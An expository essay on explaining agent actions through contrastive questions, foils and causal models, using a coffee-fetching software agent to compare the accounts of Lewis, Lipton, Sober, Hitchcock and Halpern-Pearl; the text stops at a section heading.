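# Why did the agent do that? Explaining actions by contrasts, causes, reasons and goals

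## Four kinds of question about an action

Explaining an action means telling someone why an agent did it. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a program. Philosophers have worked on the subject since Aristotle, and psychologists have studied how people explain one another's behaviour for more than fifty years. Computer scientists worked on it with the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, dropped it, and later returned to it under the name "explainable AI". Most of the newer work deals with learned models that classify or predict. Winikoff (2026) points out in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* that much less of it deals with programs that act. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophy and psychology, Miller (2017) complained that most researchers in the field rely on their own intuition of what a good explanation is.

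Explaining an action is hard partly because "Why did it do that?" can mean several different things. A good answer to one of these questions may be useless, or even false, as an answer to another.

### An agent fetches coffee

The following story about Jo, an academic visiting another university, comes from *Why Bad Coffee?* by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues. Winikoff later retold it with a software agent in Jo's place.

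An agent in an office wants coffee and has three ways to get it. The kitchen has free, low-quality coffee, but the machine needs a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. Ann, who works down the hall, has a pod machine that makes decent free coffee, but she has to be in her office. A shop sells good coffee. This morning the agent's own card and a colleague's are both available, the agent has some money, and Ann is out. The agent picks up its own card, walks to the kitchen and gets its coffee.

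An *agent* is anything that takes in its situation and chooses actions in response. A *goal* is a state of affairs the agent is trying to bring about, here having coffee. A *plan* is a set of actions, usually in order, that leads from the starting state to the goal, such as picking up the card, going to the kitchen and using the machine. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each situation, the action the agent takes or the probability of each action. For example, when the card is in reach and Ann is out, a coffee policy might have the agent pick up the card nine times in ten and otherwise head for the shop. Coffee is not part of this rule, and an agent could follow the rule without storing any goal.

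The agent in the story is an easier case because it is a BDI agent, meaning its programmer gave it explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. When Winikoff writes that it believes Ann is out or prefers one card to another, those words refer to things one can look up in the program.

### One act, four answers

Take the moment when the agent picks up its card. Someone watching could ask:

- What is it doing, or what does it intend? It is getting coffee from the kitchen.
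- How will it get there? It will take the card, walk to the kitchen and work the machine.
- Why did it pick up its own card rather than a colleague's? It had its own card, and it prefers using that to borrowing one.
- What is the card for? The kitchen machine won't run without one.

All four answers are true, but they are not interchangeable. "To get coffee from the kitchen" is a poor reply to someone who wonders why the agent didn't borrow a card, because a borrowed card would have got the same coffee. "It prefers its own card" doesn't help a visitor who has never seen a coffee machine with a card reader. The questions about intention and purpose sound alike, but that visitor may be able to answer only one of them. She may know that the agent is trying to get coffee from the kitchen and still not see what the card has to do with it, because she doesn't know how the machine works.

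The question about the two cards has a standard form, "why P rather than Q?". Philosophers call P, the thing that happened, the *fact*, and Q, the alternative that did not happen, the *foil*. Naming the foil shortens the answer a great deal. Asked only "why did you pick up your own card?", Winikoff's agent produces six items: it wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, Ann was out, it prefers its own card to a colleague's, and it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. Asked why it took its own card *instead of a colleague's*, it produces two, the card it had and its preference for using it. The other four would have been just as true had it borrowed a card, so they cannot account for the difference. (The program gets both lists from its tree of goals, and the foil works as a filter.)

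Researchers differ on which of these questions they call "why". Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, define three queries for agents whose internal workings nobody can inspect. "What do you intend to do?" returns the goals that the agent is likely enough to reach from its current state. "How do you plan to?" returns a course of action from that state to the goal. "Why do you do this action?" returns a goal that the action makes more likely. They say they could have phrased the last query as "what for?" and kept "why" only so that each query would have its own keyword. So they use "why" to ask what the card is for, whereas Winikoff uses it to ask about the two cards. They add that their method can also produce a contrastive answer if one runs the query on two different actions and compares the replies.

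The questions can also be divided differently. Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer's *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Agent Behavior* splits "Why did you perform this action?" into five: what goal the agent had, why it wanted that goal, why the action achieves it, why it acted at that moment, and why it did this rather than something else. Two of these add something to the coffee story. We can ask why the agent wants coffee at all, which the kitchen machine doesn't explain. We can also ask why it picked up the card at that moment, and the answer is that the machine comes next.

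### What "why" leaves open

According to Miller, the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes two senses of "why". "How come?" is a request for the process that led to something, and "what for?" is a request for a reason. Planets are round because of physics, but their roundness has no purpose. Ball bearings are round because a designer needed them to roll. Both senses can apply to a single act. The agent picked up its card because a condition in its program was true, and also in order to work the machine.

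Even after the sense of the question is fixed, the foil may be unclear, because it can depend on which word is stressed. "Why did the agent pick up its *own* card?" contrasts the card with a colleague's. "Why did the agent pick up its own *card*?" contrasts it with, say, the agent's money, and the answer is that the agent was heading for the kitchen and not the shop. "Why did the *agent* pick up its own card?" contrasts the agent with somebody else who might have gone, so the answer has to do with whose errand it was. Miller gives the example of Elizabeth, who opens a door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was leaving the door shut, but a bad one if the alternative was turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well. People are good at picking up the intended foil from language and tone, Miller notes, but a program that receives a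 typed question has only the language to go on.

The best-known example is an anecdote about Willie Sutton, who robbed American banks from the 1920s on. In the philosopher Alan Garfinkel's version, which Evolving Thoughts' *50 words for snow 7* (2017) retells, a priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies, "That's where the money is." His answer is true and fits the words of the question exactly, but it explains why he robs banks instead of corner stores. The priest wanted to know why he robs instead of making an honest living.

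Sober's *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories* gives several more foils, each with a different answer. Willie robbed banks rather than candy stores because banks have more money on hand. Perhaps he robbed a bank rather than a bar because bar owners, unlike bank tellers, keep weapons within reach and are willing to use them. Perhaps Willie did the robbery rather than Sue because the two belonged to the same gang and tossed a coin for the job. The coin toss would be a good explanation of why it was Willie, even though it has nothing to do with money.

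Sutton denied ever saying the line and, according to Snopes, credited it to "some enterprising reporter". Futility Closet's *Willie Sutton* (2005) quotes the answer he did give, which addresses the priest's question. It begins "Because I enjoyed it. I loved it", and he adds that the money was only "the chips".

Writers disagree about whether every why-question has a foil. Most hold that it does, and that the asker often leaves it unspoken. Miller cites two dissenters, Van Bouwel and Weber, who think that some people ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, to see how it fits into the world, and that people have a foil in mind mainly when something has surprised them. Someone who asks about the card out of curiosity may well be content with all six items, while someone who expected the agent to borrow a card wants only two.

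### Questions that resemble a why-question

"What would the agent have done if Ann had been in?" is a *counterfactual question*. It is easy to confuse with a contrastive question because both involve something that did not happen. In Winikoff's account, a contrastive question is about an action the agent took, compared with an alternative, whereas a counterfactual question is a hypothetical about something that was never done. Miller distinguishes the two by cause and effect. A foil is a different *outcome*, such as the agent borrowing a card. In a counterfactual, in the sense that matters for causation, one changes a *cause*, for example by supposing that the agent's own card is missing, and works out what follows.

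The two kinds of question are related, since finding out why something happened usually involves imagining that some cause was absent and asking whether the thing would still have happened. But an answer to one need not contain an answer to the other. Winikoff's six items include the fact that Ann was out, but no ranking of her pod coffee against kitchen coffee, because the agent didn't have that choice while she was away. So the full explanation of what the agent did doesn't tell us what it would have done if Ann had been at her desk. In the earlier version of the story, Jo does rank pod coffee above kitchen coffee, which would make that question easy to answer. The two kinds of question also have different presuppositions. If we ask the agent why it used Ann's machine, the only correct reply is that it didn't, but we can still properly ask what would have led it to do so.

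Someone who asks for a *justification* wants to know why the action was a good one. Following earlier work, Miller distinguishes justification from explanation because a justification need not describe how the agent actually decided. Suppose the office has a rule against lending cards. "Staff should use their own cards" then justifies what the agent did. But if the programmer ranked the agent's own card first because it was closer, the rule played no part in the choice, and it would be false to offer it as the explanation. The two are easy to confuse because the same sentence can serve as both. There is also a motive for conflating them. Miller observes that when the aim is to make people trust a system, persuading them that a decision was right could come to matter more than telling them its true cause.

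Another kind of question is about *prediction*. A colleague who has watched the agent for a hundred mornings can say what it will do on the next one without knowing why. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier methods that count how often an agent takes each action in each situation, and use the counts to answer "What will you do when X?" The answers cover only the agent's next step and give no information about its goals. The psychologist Fritz Heider thought that people look for explanations largely to predict and control what happens around them, and explanations do help with prediction, especially when circumstances change. If the kitchen machine starts taking coins, a colleague who has only watched the agent would expect it to go on picking up its card, while someone who knows what the card was for has reason to doubt it.

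### Who is asking

Suppose the agent keeps a log, and this morning's entry reads "getOwnCard selected; ownCard = true". This may be enough for the programmer, who knows the other options and can see that the right condition triggered the right branch. But a colleague who had hoped for coffee from the shop wants to know why the agent came back from the kitchen. The entry is accurate, but it wouldn't answer his question even in plain English, because it concerns a choice between two cards and he is asking about a choice between two kinds of coffee.

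This happened with Mycin, a medical expert system of the 1970s. It could explain its reasoning, but according to GOAL's *Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents*, the people who found that useful were mainly the developers debugging it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe the general difficulty: the most reliable explanation of a complex model would be a detailed breakdown of its code, but the easiest to understand might be a simplified and possibly misleading description. They give the example of a cook who is asked why there is a pot on the hob. The cook will say that there is going to be pasta, not that the pot was full of water and the hob was free, though both were conditions for putting it there.

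Harbers and colleagues ran into the problem while building a virtual job applicant for negotiation training. In their first version, the agent proposed a forty-hour week and explained that it wanted to explore both sides' wishes about working hours, because it wanted to explore all wishes. It explained that it accepted a good offer because it wanted to go through the bidding phase. The developers found these answers useless and rebuilt the agent's tree of goals. The new agent explained that it proposed forty hours because it wanted time to prepare for a trip, and that it accepted a good offer because it wanted to travel round the world in a year. The developers judged these answers much more useful, but didn't test them on trainees. A programmer checking whether the agent moves through the phases of a negotiation in the right order might well prefer the old answers.

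Both versions behaved identically, so a trainee who watched every move could not have told which agent was saving up for a trip.

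## How a contrast selects the causes that explain

A trainee who could read both programs would soon have found which agent had the trip in its program. But an agent's program contains far more than anyone asking about one action wants to know, and it is only part of what caused the action. When the coffee agent picks up its card, a condition in its code is true and the card is within reach. Somebody also decided that the kitchen machine should need a card, somebody issued one to the agent, and long before that people started drinking coffee. If any of these had been missing, the agent would not have picked up that card. An explanation has to leave out most of these causes, and philosophers have tried to say which ones it should keep.

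### The causal history of an action

The philosopher David Lewis holds in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its *causal history*, which is all the events it depends on, directly or through a chain. He counts one event as depending on another if the first would not have happened, or would have been much less likely, without the second.

Lewis's example is a car crash. The road was icy, a tyre was bald, the driver was drunk, the corner was blind and another car was coming. Each of these had causes too. Something in the driver's childhood made him reckless, and his recklessness contributed to both the drinking and the bald tyre. The building of the road and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother are also part of the crash's causal history. If one person says the bald tyre caused the crash and another says the drinking did, Lewis doesn't think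 they disagree about what happened. They are interested in different parts of that history, one perhaps in what a mechanic could have fixed and the other in whom to blame.

An explainer doesn't have to name a cause. Lewis imagines someone asking why a CIA man was there when "His Excellency dropped dead", and being told that it was just a coincidence. The answer gives information about the causal history because it rules out a plot, though it doesn't mention anything that brought the man there.

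This is far more permissive than the long-dominant theory of Carl Hempel, who held that an ideal explanation deduces the event from laws of nature and particular facts. Hempel compared anything less to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere. Lewis replied that explanatory information is more like treasure scattered by a shipwreck. Nobody will ever find all of it, but every coin is worth having and may help us find more.

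The grandmother is part of the crash's causal history. If any truth about that history is explanatory information, we cannot use the thesis to explain why nobody investigating the crash would mention her. Lewis leaves the selection to the person asking, who can indicate which part of the history they want to hear about, for example by adding "rather than" to the question.

### Three accounts of "why P rather than Q?"

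Lewis went to Melbourne in 1979 because Monash University invited him. If someone asks why he went there rather than to Oxford, the invitation is a good answer. His liking for places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains was also among the causes of his trip, but it is a bad answer because it would equally have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford.

Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, uses this example and a medical one to compare three accounts of what an answer has to contain:

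- On the *exclusion account*, we explain P and then note that, since P happened, Q could not.
- On Lewis's account, we cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened.
- On Lipton's account, we cite a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event from the history of not-Q. He calls this the *Difference Condition*.

In the medical example, Smith has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. Only people with untreated syphilis get paresis, though most of them never do. Here Q is Jones getting paresis, so the history of not-Q is the history of Jones not getting it. The table gives each account's verdict on some possible answers.

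| Proposed answer | Does it explain the contrast? | Exclusion | Lewis | Lipton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monash invited him, and Oxford did not | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| He likes to be near good friends, and has them in both places | No | Yes | No | No |
| Monash invited him, and so did Oxford | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Smith had syphilis, and Jones did not | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Smith had syphilis, and so did Jones | No | No | Yes | No |

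The exclusion account does not work for Smith and Jones, because Smith's illness did not protect Jones from getting ill too. It also works badly for the Oxford example, because it implies that whatever explains why Lewis went to Monash also explains why he went there rather than anywhere else he could have been at the time. Changing the foil could then never turn a good answer into a bad one.

Lewis's account allows for the change of foil but counts too many causes as explanatory. If Monash and Oxford both invited Lewis, the Monash invitation no longer explains why he chose Monash over Oxford. Yet it still passes his test, because it was a cause of his going to Monash and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. Similarly, Smith's syphilis passes the test even if Jones also had syphilis, because Smith's syphilis would never have caused Jones's paresis.

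Applying the test to kinds of cause instead of particular causes handles the case of the two invitations, but it also rejects the good answer in the original story. The answer must now cite a cause of a kind that would not have produced Q. An invitation fails this test in the case of the two invitations, since an invitation would have been a cause of going to Oxford too. But it also fails in the original story, where Oxford never sent one, because if Lewis only goes where he is invited, an invitation would have been among the causes of any trip to Oxford.

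Lipton bases his own account on the method of difference, which John Stuart Mill described as a way of finding causes. We compare a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where it does not, and look for something present only in the first. Lipton uses this difference to explain the effect. His explanations therefore depend on whether Oxford actually invited Lewis and whether Jones actually had syphilis.

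The coffee agent's choice of card is like the case of two invitations, because both its own card and a colleague's were available. Winikoff's program selects causes by a test very close to Lewis's, and it gives two: the agent had its own card, and it preferred to use that card. Lipton's condition would drop the first, since only the preference made a difference. Someone who could see both cards on the desk would probably prefer Lipton's shorter answer, but someone who didn't know the agent had its own card would need the first cause too.

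### Which events correspond

Lipton admits that his condition is too simple. Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that doesn't help explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. So we need a way of telling which missing event "corresponds" to the cause. Elzein (2018), in *The demand for contrastive explanations*, quotes Lipton's rule from *Inference to the Best Explanation* that the corresponding event is one that would stand to Q as the cause of P stands to P. An Oxford invitation would stand to an Oxford trip as the Monash invitation stood to the Monash trip, but a Cambridge invitation would not.

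This works well when there are two actual cases to compare, such as Smith and Jones, but it is harder to apply when there is only one. The mercury in a thermometer rises rather than falls because the temperature went up, but there is no second thermometer where the temperature didn't rise. Lipton raises this problem and leaves it open, along with the question of what to say when there are several differences and some of them favor the other outcome.

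Sober thinks that single cases refute the condition. Suppose a coin with a heavy bias towards heads lands heads. The bias explains why it landed heads rather than tails, but it does so by being a cause of both facts, that the coin landed heads and that it did not land tails. There are no separate histories to compare. The agent's preference for its own card is like this too, since the same ranking led it to take one card and leave the other. Sober's replacement makes no use of correspondence. A true description X explains why P rather than Q when X describes something that caused P and also caused not-Q, and when

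Pr<sub>X</sub>(P) > Pr<sub>X</sub>(Q),

that is, when X makes P more probable than Q. The causes may be separate, as with Smith and Jones, or one cause may do both jobs.

Lipton has another view of foils, which explains why people ask about Jones when Smith is the patient. He suggests that we really want to know how Smith's past would have been different if Smith had stayed healthy. That question is too vague on its own, because there are countless ways to avoid an illness. Bringing in Jones makes it more definite. We hold Smith's past fixed wherever it resembles Jones's, which we can do without knowing what the resemblances are, and ask what else would have had to be different.

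The choice of foil therefore decides which causes we take for granted. Lipton borrows the case of a famine in India, which a peasant blames on the drought and a World Health Organization official blames on the government's failure to store food. If we ask why there was a famine this year rather than in other years, we take the lack of stores for granted, and the answer is the drought. If we ask why there was a famine in India rather than in other countries with a drought, the answer is the lack of stores. A colleague may likewise ask why the agent went to the kitchen today when it went to the shop yesterday. The answer can't be that Ann was out or that the agent had money if both were true on both days, but it could be that the agent left its card at home yesterday.

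Foils also have a practical use. Lipton imagines that his car is belching black smoke and that God gives him a complete deduction of the smoke from the laws of nature. Many of the causes in that deduction also make the car run, so removing one might just stop the engine. Knowing why the car is smoking *rather than running normally* would be much more useful for repairing it.

### Explaining by what did not happen

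Suppose the agent ranks Ann's coffee above the kitchen's, as Jo did in the earlier version of the story. If we ask why it went to the kitchen rather than to Ann's office, "Because Ann was out" is an excellent answer, but Lipton's condition seems to exclude it. The condition requires something that was present in the history of the fact and missing from the other history. Here the relevant factor, Ann's being at her desk, is missing from the history of what happened.

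In *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012) amend the condition to allow such answers. The difference may be a cause of P with no counterpart in the other history, or the absence from P's history of something the other history contains. They argue for this by swapping fact and foil. If Ann's being in would explain why the agent went to her office rather than the kitchen, then her being out should explain why it went to the kitchen rather than her office. Since one can swap any contrast this way, they think potentially half of all causal explanations cite something that did not happen.

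But many things did not happen. In their example, milk went sour because Clover, who had been using it, didn't put it back in the fridge. The Queen didn't put it back either, and if she had, it would have stayed fresh. The problem is to say why only Clover's omission explains the sour milk. In later work, Lewis was willing to count all such absences as causes and to say that most of them are not worth mentioning. He gave the example of the absence of nerve gas, which is keeping us alive at this moment.

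Lavelle and her co-authors use the foil to exclude irrelevant absences from the start. When Daisy's houseplant dies because she didn't water it, the alternative we have in mind is a living plant in a house that Daisy looks after by herself. Nobody else waters the plant in that alternative, so nobody else's failure to water it makes a difference. Similarly, the absence of nerve gas explains why we are alive if we are comparing ourselves with people who are dying of it. In an ordinary office, "why are we alive rather than dead?" doesn't specify any particular death, so the question is too indefinite for the absence of gas to be a true answer, even a dull one.

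This solution mostly moves the difficulty elsewhere. We still need a reason to include Daisy's watering in the normal alternative and leave out the neighbour's, and that reason will often be our view of whose job it was. Lavelle and colleagues accept that context settles this, and say that it does so earlier, by fixing the question. The psychologists Besch and Gerstenberg studied how people fill in an unstated foil. Their participants read short stories and judged which alternative someone asking "why?" had in mind. People's judgments in hindsight about what could have happened instead predicted their choices better than their earlier expectations did, and better than an alternative's similarity to the actual outcome.

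We can test a claim about an absence by supplying the missing thing and leaving everything else alone. If we still don't get the foil, the absence was not the explanation. Daisy's housekeeper might admit that he didn't water the plant but point out that it had a fatal mould and would have died anyway. With a program, we can actually run the test by putting Ann back at her desk, running the morning again and seeing where the agent goes.

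Choosing a starting point is harder when the foil never happened and someone has to make up its history. Clover forgot the milk because a phone call about a job interview distracted her. We could imagine a morning on which she remembered despite the call, or one on which the phone didn't ring. Each gives a true answer, and Lavelle and colleagues think the call might be the better answer. For the agent, we could likewise start from Ann's empty chair or from the meeting that took her out of the room.

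### Two uses of "rather than"

The trouble with single cases may come from treating two sorts of question as one. In *Explanation and determination*, Victor Gijsbers (2011) argues that "why did Smith rather than Jones get paresis?" needs two explanations: why Smith got paresis instead of staying healthy, and why Jones stayed healthy instead. Both explanations use the same generalisation, that people get paresis only from untreated syphilis. He calls this a *contrast of parallels*.

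"Why did Adam eat the apple rather than throw it away?" needs only one explanation. Adam could not do both with the same apple, so if we explain why he ate it, given that he would do one or the other, we also explain why he didn't throw it away. Gijsbers calls these options a *contrast class*. The members of a contrast class must exclude one another; otherwise the question either makes no sense or rests on a mistake. "Why did Adam eat the apple rather than wear a red sweater?" is baffling unless we can think of a reason he couldn't do both. If someone asks why he ate the apple rather than the pear when he meant to eat both, a good answer begins by correcting the assumption that he would eat only one.

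The grammar of a question does not always show which sort it is. "Why did Jones rather than Smith win first prize?" names two people, as the paresis question does, but if there is only one first prize, it is about a single competition. A single fact, that Jones wrote the better essay, answers it.

Gijsbers's distinction fits the agent's morning well. "Why its own card rather than a colleague's?" is about one choice between mutually exclusive options, and a ranking of those options answers it. "Why the kitchen today and the shop yesterday?" is about two choices, so the answer has to cover both days. Lipton's condition, with its two histories, was made for the second question. The difficulties over thermometers and biased coins arise when we apply it to a single choice.

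Lipton would resist the division. On his view, Jones stands in for what might have happened to Smith, and the underlying question is about Smith alone, so both sorts of question contrast what happened with what might have happened. That seems right for a doctor treating Smith, but wrong for someone who expected both men to fall ill and is just as puzzled that Jones didn't.

### Is there always a foil?

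Philosophers who think that every explanation is contrastive rely on examples like Willie Sutton's banks, where the question has no definite answer until someone supplies a foil. Opponents such as Dennis Temple and John Carroll treat "why P rather than Q?" as two plain questions, "why P?" and "why not Q?".

In Lipton's counterexample, he went to the theatre to see *Jumpers* when *Candide* was also on. His taste for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but may not explain why he saw *Jumpers*, since it doesn't explain why he went out at all. Carroll answers that his taste explains that he saw *Jumpers* too. Against this, *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2017) describes a man who keeps sticking a knife into his hand and, when asked why, says that putting the hand in a fire would hurt even more. The man may have explained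 why he chose the knife rather than the fire, but he hasn't explained why he is stabbing himself.

Christopher Hitchcock's *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism* (1999) offers a better way to analyze contrasts. On his account, explaining why P rather than Q means explaining P while assuming that one of the two happened. If we assume that Lipton was going to one play or the other, his taste is enough to explain which one he went to.

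On the other side, Paul Humphreys and Paul Markwick object that someone may wonder why a piece of copper burned green without wondering why it burned green rather than red. One can always rewrite "why P?" as "why P rather than not-P?", but adding "rather than not-P" rules nothing out, so it looks like a way to save the theory. Gijsbers suggests that someone who really has no contrast in mind is asking for everything that made any difference to the green flame. The answers to particular contrasts are then pieces of that complete explanation, which nobody could ever give, and the two camps disagree only about whether to call the pieces or the whole an "explanation". Shan argues more harshly in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* that the distinction between contrastive and non-contrastive explanation may not be very useful if no one ever has a complete explanation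 and real answers turn out to involve several contrasts at once.

The dispute matters less than it sounds for someone building an agent, because the six items the coffee agent gives in reply to a plain "why?" are also an incomplete explanation. They leave out the programmer, the makers of the coffee machine and whatever took Ann out of her office.

### When nothing favours one option

Contrasts raise another problem when the agent had equally good reasons for doing something else. Suppose it has left its own card at home and finds two colleagues' cards on the desk, equally near and both free to borrow. It takes the one on the left because it wants coffee, the machine needs a card and the owner doesn't mind. These reasons apply equally to the card on the right, so none of them explains why the agent took the left card rather than the right one.

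Elzein discusses choices like this because of an argument about free will. Some philosophers hold that people are responsible for a choice only if something about them explains why they made it rather than another; otherwise, they say, it was luck. They have often assumed that a choice escapes this objection if earlier causes determined it. Elzein replies that determinism doesn't provide the right sort of explanation. Someone who wants a beer and also wants to stay sober has reasons on both sides. A complete description of her brain might show that she was bound to order the beer, without including anything she would recognise as a reason for preferring it. Even a psychological cause may be of the wrong sort. In another of Elzein's cases, Natalia has to choose between two equally talented job candidates, one of whom is wearing a blue shirt. Earlier that day she happened to see something pleasant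 that was also blue. If that tips the balance, it explains why she chose him over the other candidate, but it wasn't her reason for choosing him.

Elzein also uses computers to make this point. A program that has to settle a tie often calls a "random" number generator, which is usually entirely deterministic and only looks arbitrary from any point of view we care about. Or it may take whichever option comes first in a list. If the left card was first in the agent's list, then the order of the list is a true and complete explanation of why the agent took the left card rather than the right. A programmer may need to know this, but it would be false to tell the cards' owners that the agent preferred the left one. The agent's reasons still explain why it took a card rather than going without coffee, but not why it took the left one, since either card would have done.

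### When the agent samples its action

Now suppose the agent has its own card again and some money, and its policy is to go to the kitchen with probability 0.7 and to the shop with probability 0.3. Suppose also that the draw is truly random, so nothing that happened earlier determines it. One morning the agent goes to the shop. Can anything explain why it went there rather than to the kitchen?

Lewis says no, and he would say the same if the agent had gone to the kitchen. He accepts that chance events can be explained. The trip to the shop has a causal history, which includes the agent's wanting coffee and having money, and reporting that history can answer a plain "why?". But an answer to a "rather than" question must say how the actual history differs from the one the other outcome would have had, and when a chance process could have gone either way there is no such difference. Even if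 the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, the likelier outcome would have no contrastive explanation.

Hitchcock calls this position "an untenable compromise". If chance events can have explanations at all, he argues, then they can have contrastive ones. Sober sets out the test that Hitchcock uses. A fact X is relevant to why P rather than Q if

Pr(P | X, and P or Q) ≠ Pr(P | P or Q),

with the background facts held fixed throughout. In words, we assume that one of the two outcomes happened and ask whether learning X changes the probability that it was P.

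We can try this on the agent's money. Say that it has money on half of all mornings, always has its card, and goes to the kitchen whenever it has no money. Over all mornings the probability of a trip to the shop is half of 0.3, or 0.15. On mornings with money it is 0.3. So the money is relevant to why the agent went to the shop rather than the kitchen. (Since the agent always goes to one or the other, the clause "P or Q" changes nothing here. If it sometimes stayed at its desk, those mornings would drop out of both sides.)

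The example may also be a problem for Lewis. According to Elzein, Hitchcock distinguishes between different histories and different causes. The money was in the agent's pocket whichever way the draw went, so it is part of the history in both cases. But it would have been a cause only of the trip to the shop, since having money makes a trip to the kitchen less likely. That seems to meet Lewis's requirement of a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. Lewis could answer that both trips would have resulted from the same draw, with the agent holding the same money and card. Lipton's condition gives him some support, as Elzein notes of reasons in general, because the card is related to the trip to the kitchen as the money is to the trip to the shop, and the agent had both.

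Sober takes a position between the two, requiring X to make what happened more probable than the foil. When the agent goes to the kitchen, its policy explains why it went there rather than to the shop, because the policy gives the kitchen a probability of 0.7 and the shop 0.3. When it goes to the shop, the policy doesn't explain why it didn't go to the kitchen. Over a thousand mornings with money, we could expect about seven hundred choices to have a contrastive explanation and about three hundred to have none. If the probabilities were both 0.5, we couldn't explain any of the choices this way. Sober suggests measuring the strength of an explanation by the difference between the two probabilities, which is 0.4 here and would be 1 for a cause that made the outcome certain.

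Sober also gives an argument against Hitchcock that applies to the money example. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin instead of one biased towards tails, and it lands heads. Choosing the fair coin raised the probability of heads, but the coin's being fair doesn't explain why it landed heads rather than tails. Similarly, having money raised the probability of a trip to the shop from 0 to 0.3, but the kitchen was still more likely. A colleague who hears that the agent went to the shop rather than the kitchen "because it had money" can fairly object that it usually goes to the kitchen when it has money. Hitchcock's test is a reasonable guide to which facts are relevant to the question, but Sober seems right that a fact can be relevant without answering it.

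The colleague might do better with a different foil. If he asks why the agent went to the shop today rather than yesterday, and it had no money yesterday, then having money today is a good answer. Sober makes the same point about paresis. Syphilis explains why Smith has paresis and Jones does not, but it doesn't explain why Smith got paresis rather than staying free of it, since most people with syphilis never get it.

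All this assumed real chance, which an ordinary program doesn't have. Typically, it computes a number between 0 and 1 and sends the agent to the kitchen if the number is below 0.7. If the number this morning was 0.83, that is why the agent went to the shop rather than the kitchen. A programmer who has kept the random number generator's starting value can rerun the morning and get the same trip. The number doesn't help the colleague who was hoping for kitchen coffee. He can learn more from hearing that the agent goes to the shop about three times in ten when it has money, and that this was one of those times.

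## Contrastive causes defined in a causal model

A programmer can test a causal claim by changing one thing and rerunning the coffee agent through the same morning. A *structural causal model* allows the same kind of test on paper. It is a set of variables with equations that give each variable's value in terms of the others. Computer scientists first used such models to define causes and explanations, and Miller later used them to define an answer to "why P rather than Q?".

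### A model with three variables

Three variables are enough for a first model of the morning when the agent gets its coffee from the kitchen. Each has the value 1 (true) or 0 (false):

- *Own*: the agent's own card is on the desk.
- *Colleague*: a colleague's card is on the desk.
- *Kitchen*: the agent gets coffee from the kitchen.

*Kitchen* has the equation

Kitchen = 1 if Own = 1 or Colleague = 1, and otherwise 0.

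The cards' values come from the *context*, the background that the modeller takes as given, so the model doesn't cover how the cards got onto the desk. This morning both cards are there, so Kitchen = 1.

We *set* a variable from outside by deleting its equation, giving it a value and working out the other variables from the remaining equations. If we set both cards to 0, *Kitchen* becomes 0. But if we set *Kitchen* to 0, say by unplugging the machine, both cards stay on the desk. Setting a variable differs from learning its value, because someone who only learned that the agent got no kitchen coffee could infer that neither card was there.

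### What counts as a cause

Under the "but-for" test that lawyers often use, A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. The agent's own card fails this test, because without it the agent would have borrowed a colleague's and got the same coffee. The colleague's card fails too, so the test does not distinguish the card the agent used from the one it left on the desk.

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, proposed a definition to handle such cases. In the simpler version from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, an event, or a combination of events, is an *actual cause* of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

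1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we hold them at the values they actually had and change the event, the outcome does not happen.
3. The event has no superfluous parts. Without this condition, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would count as a cause of a forest fire.

In the three-variable model, neither card is a cause by itself. If we hold *Colleague* at 1 and take away the agent's own card, the agent still gets its coffee. Only the two cards together meet the definition, so the colleague's unused card counts as half of the cause. The original definition also let us set other variables to values they never had, which would make each card a cause on its own. Neither version distinguishes the card the agent used from the one it didn't.

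We can fix this by adding which card the agent uses to the model. *UsesOwn* is 1 if the agent's own card is there, and *UsesColleague* is 1 if a colleague's card is there and *UsesOwn* = 0. *Kitchen* is now 1 if the agent uses either card. The agent did not actually use the colleague's card, so we may hold *UsesColleague* at 0. If we then take away the agent's own card, it gets no kitchen coffee, so its own card is a cause. The colleague's card is not a cause, because *UsesOwn* was actually 1, and if we hold it at 1, the agent still gets its coffee without the colleague's card. Similarly, in Halpern's standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Her throw is a cause because Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle, and we may hold that fixed.

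Holding variables fixed gives sensible results in other cases too, though it may seem odd to imagine a morning when the agent needs a card, sees one and doesn't borrow it. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, admit that the method looks ad hoc at first. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, imagine a bank that checks the credit scores of male applicants and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her score and still rejected her. A better score wouldn't have helped her either, because the bank doesn't check women's scores. But if we hold fixed that she never failed a credit check, she would have got the loan as a man. So her gender was a cause of the rejection and her credit score was not.

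Beckers (2022) points out in *Causal Explanations and XAI* that a cause in this sense need not be a good way to change the outcome. For example, hiding the agent's card would not keep the agent out of the kitchen, because it would use a colleague's card instead.

### What the asker already knows

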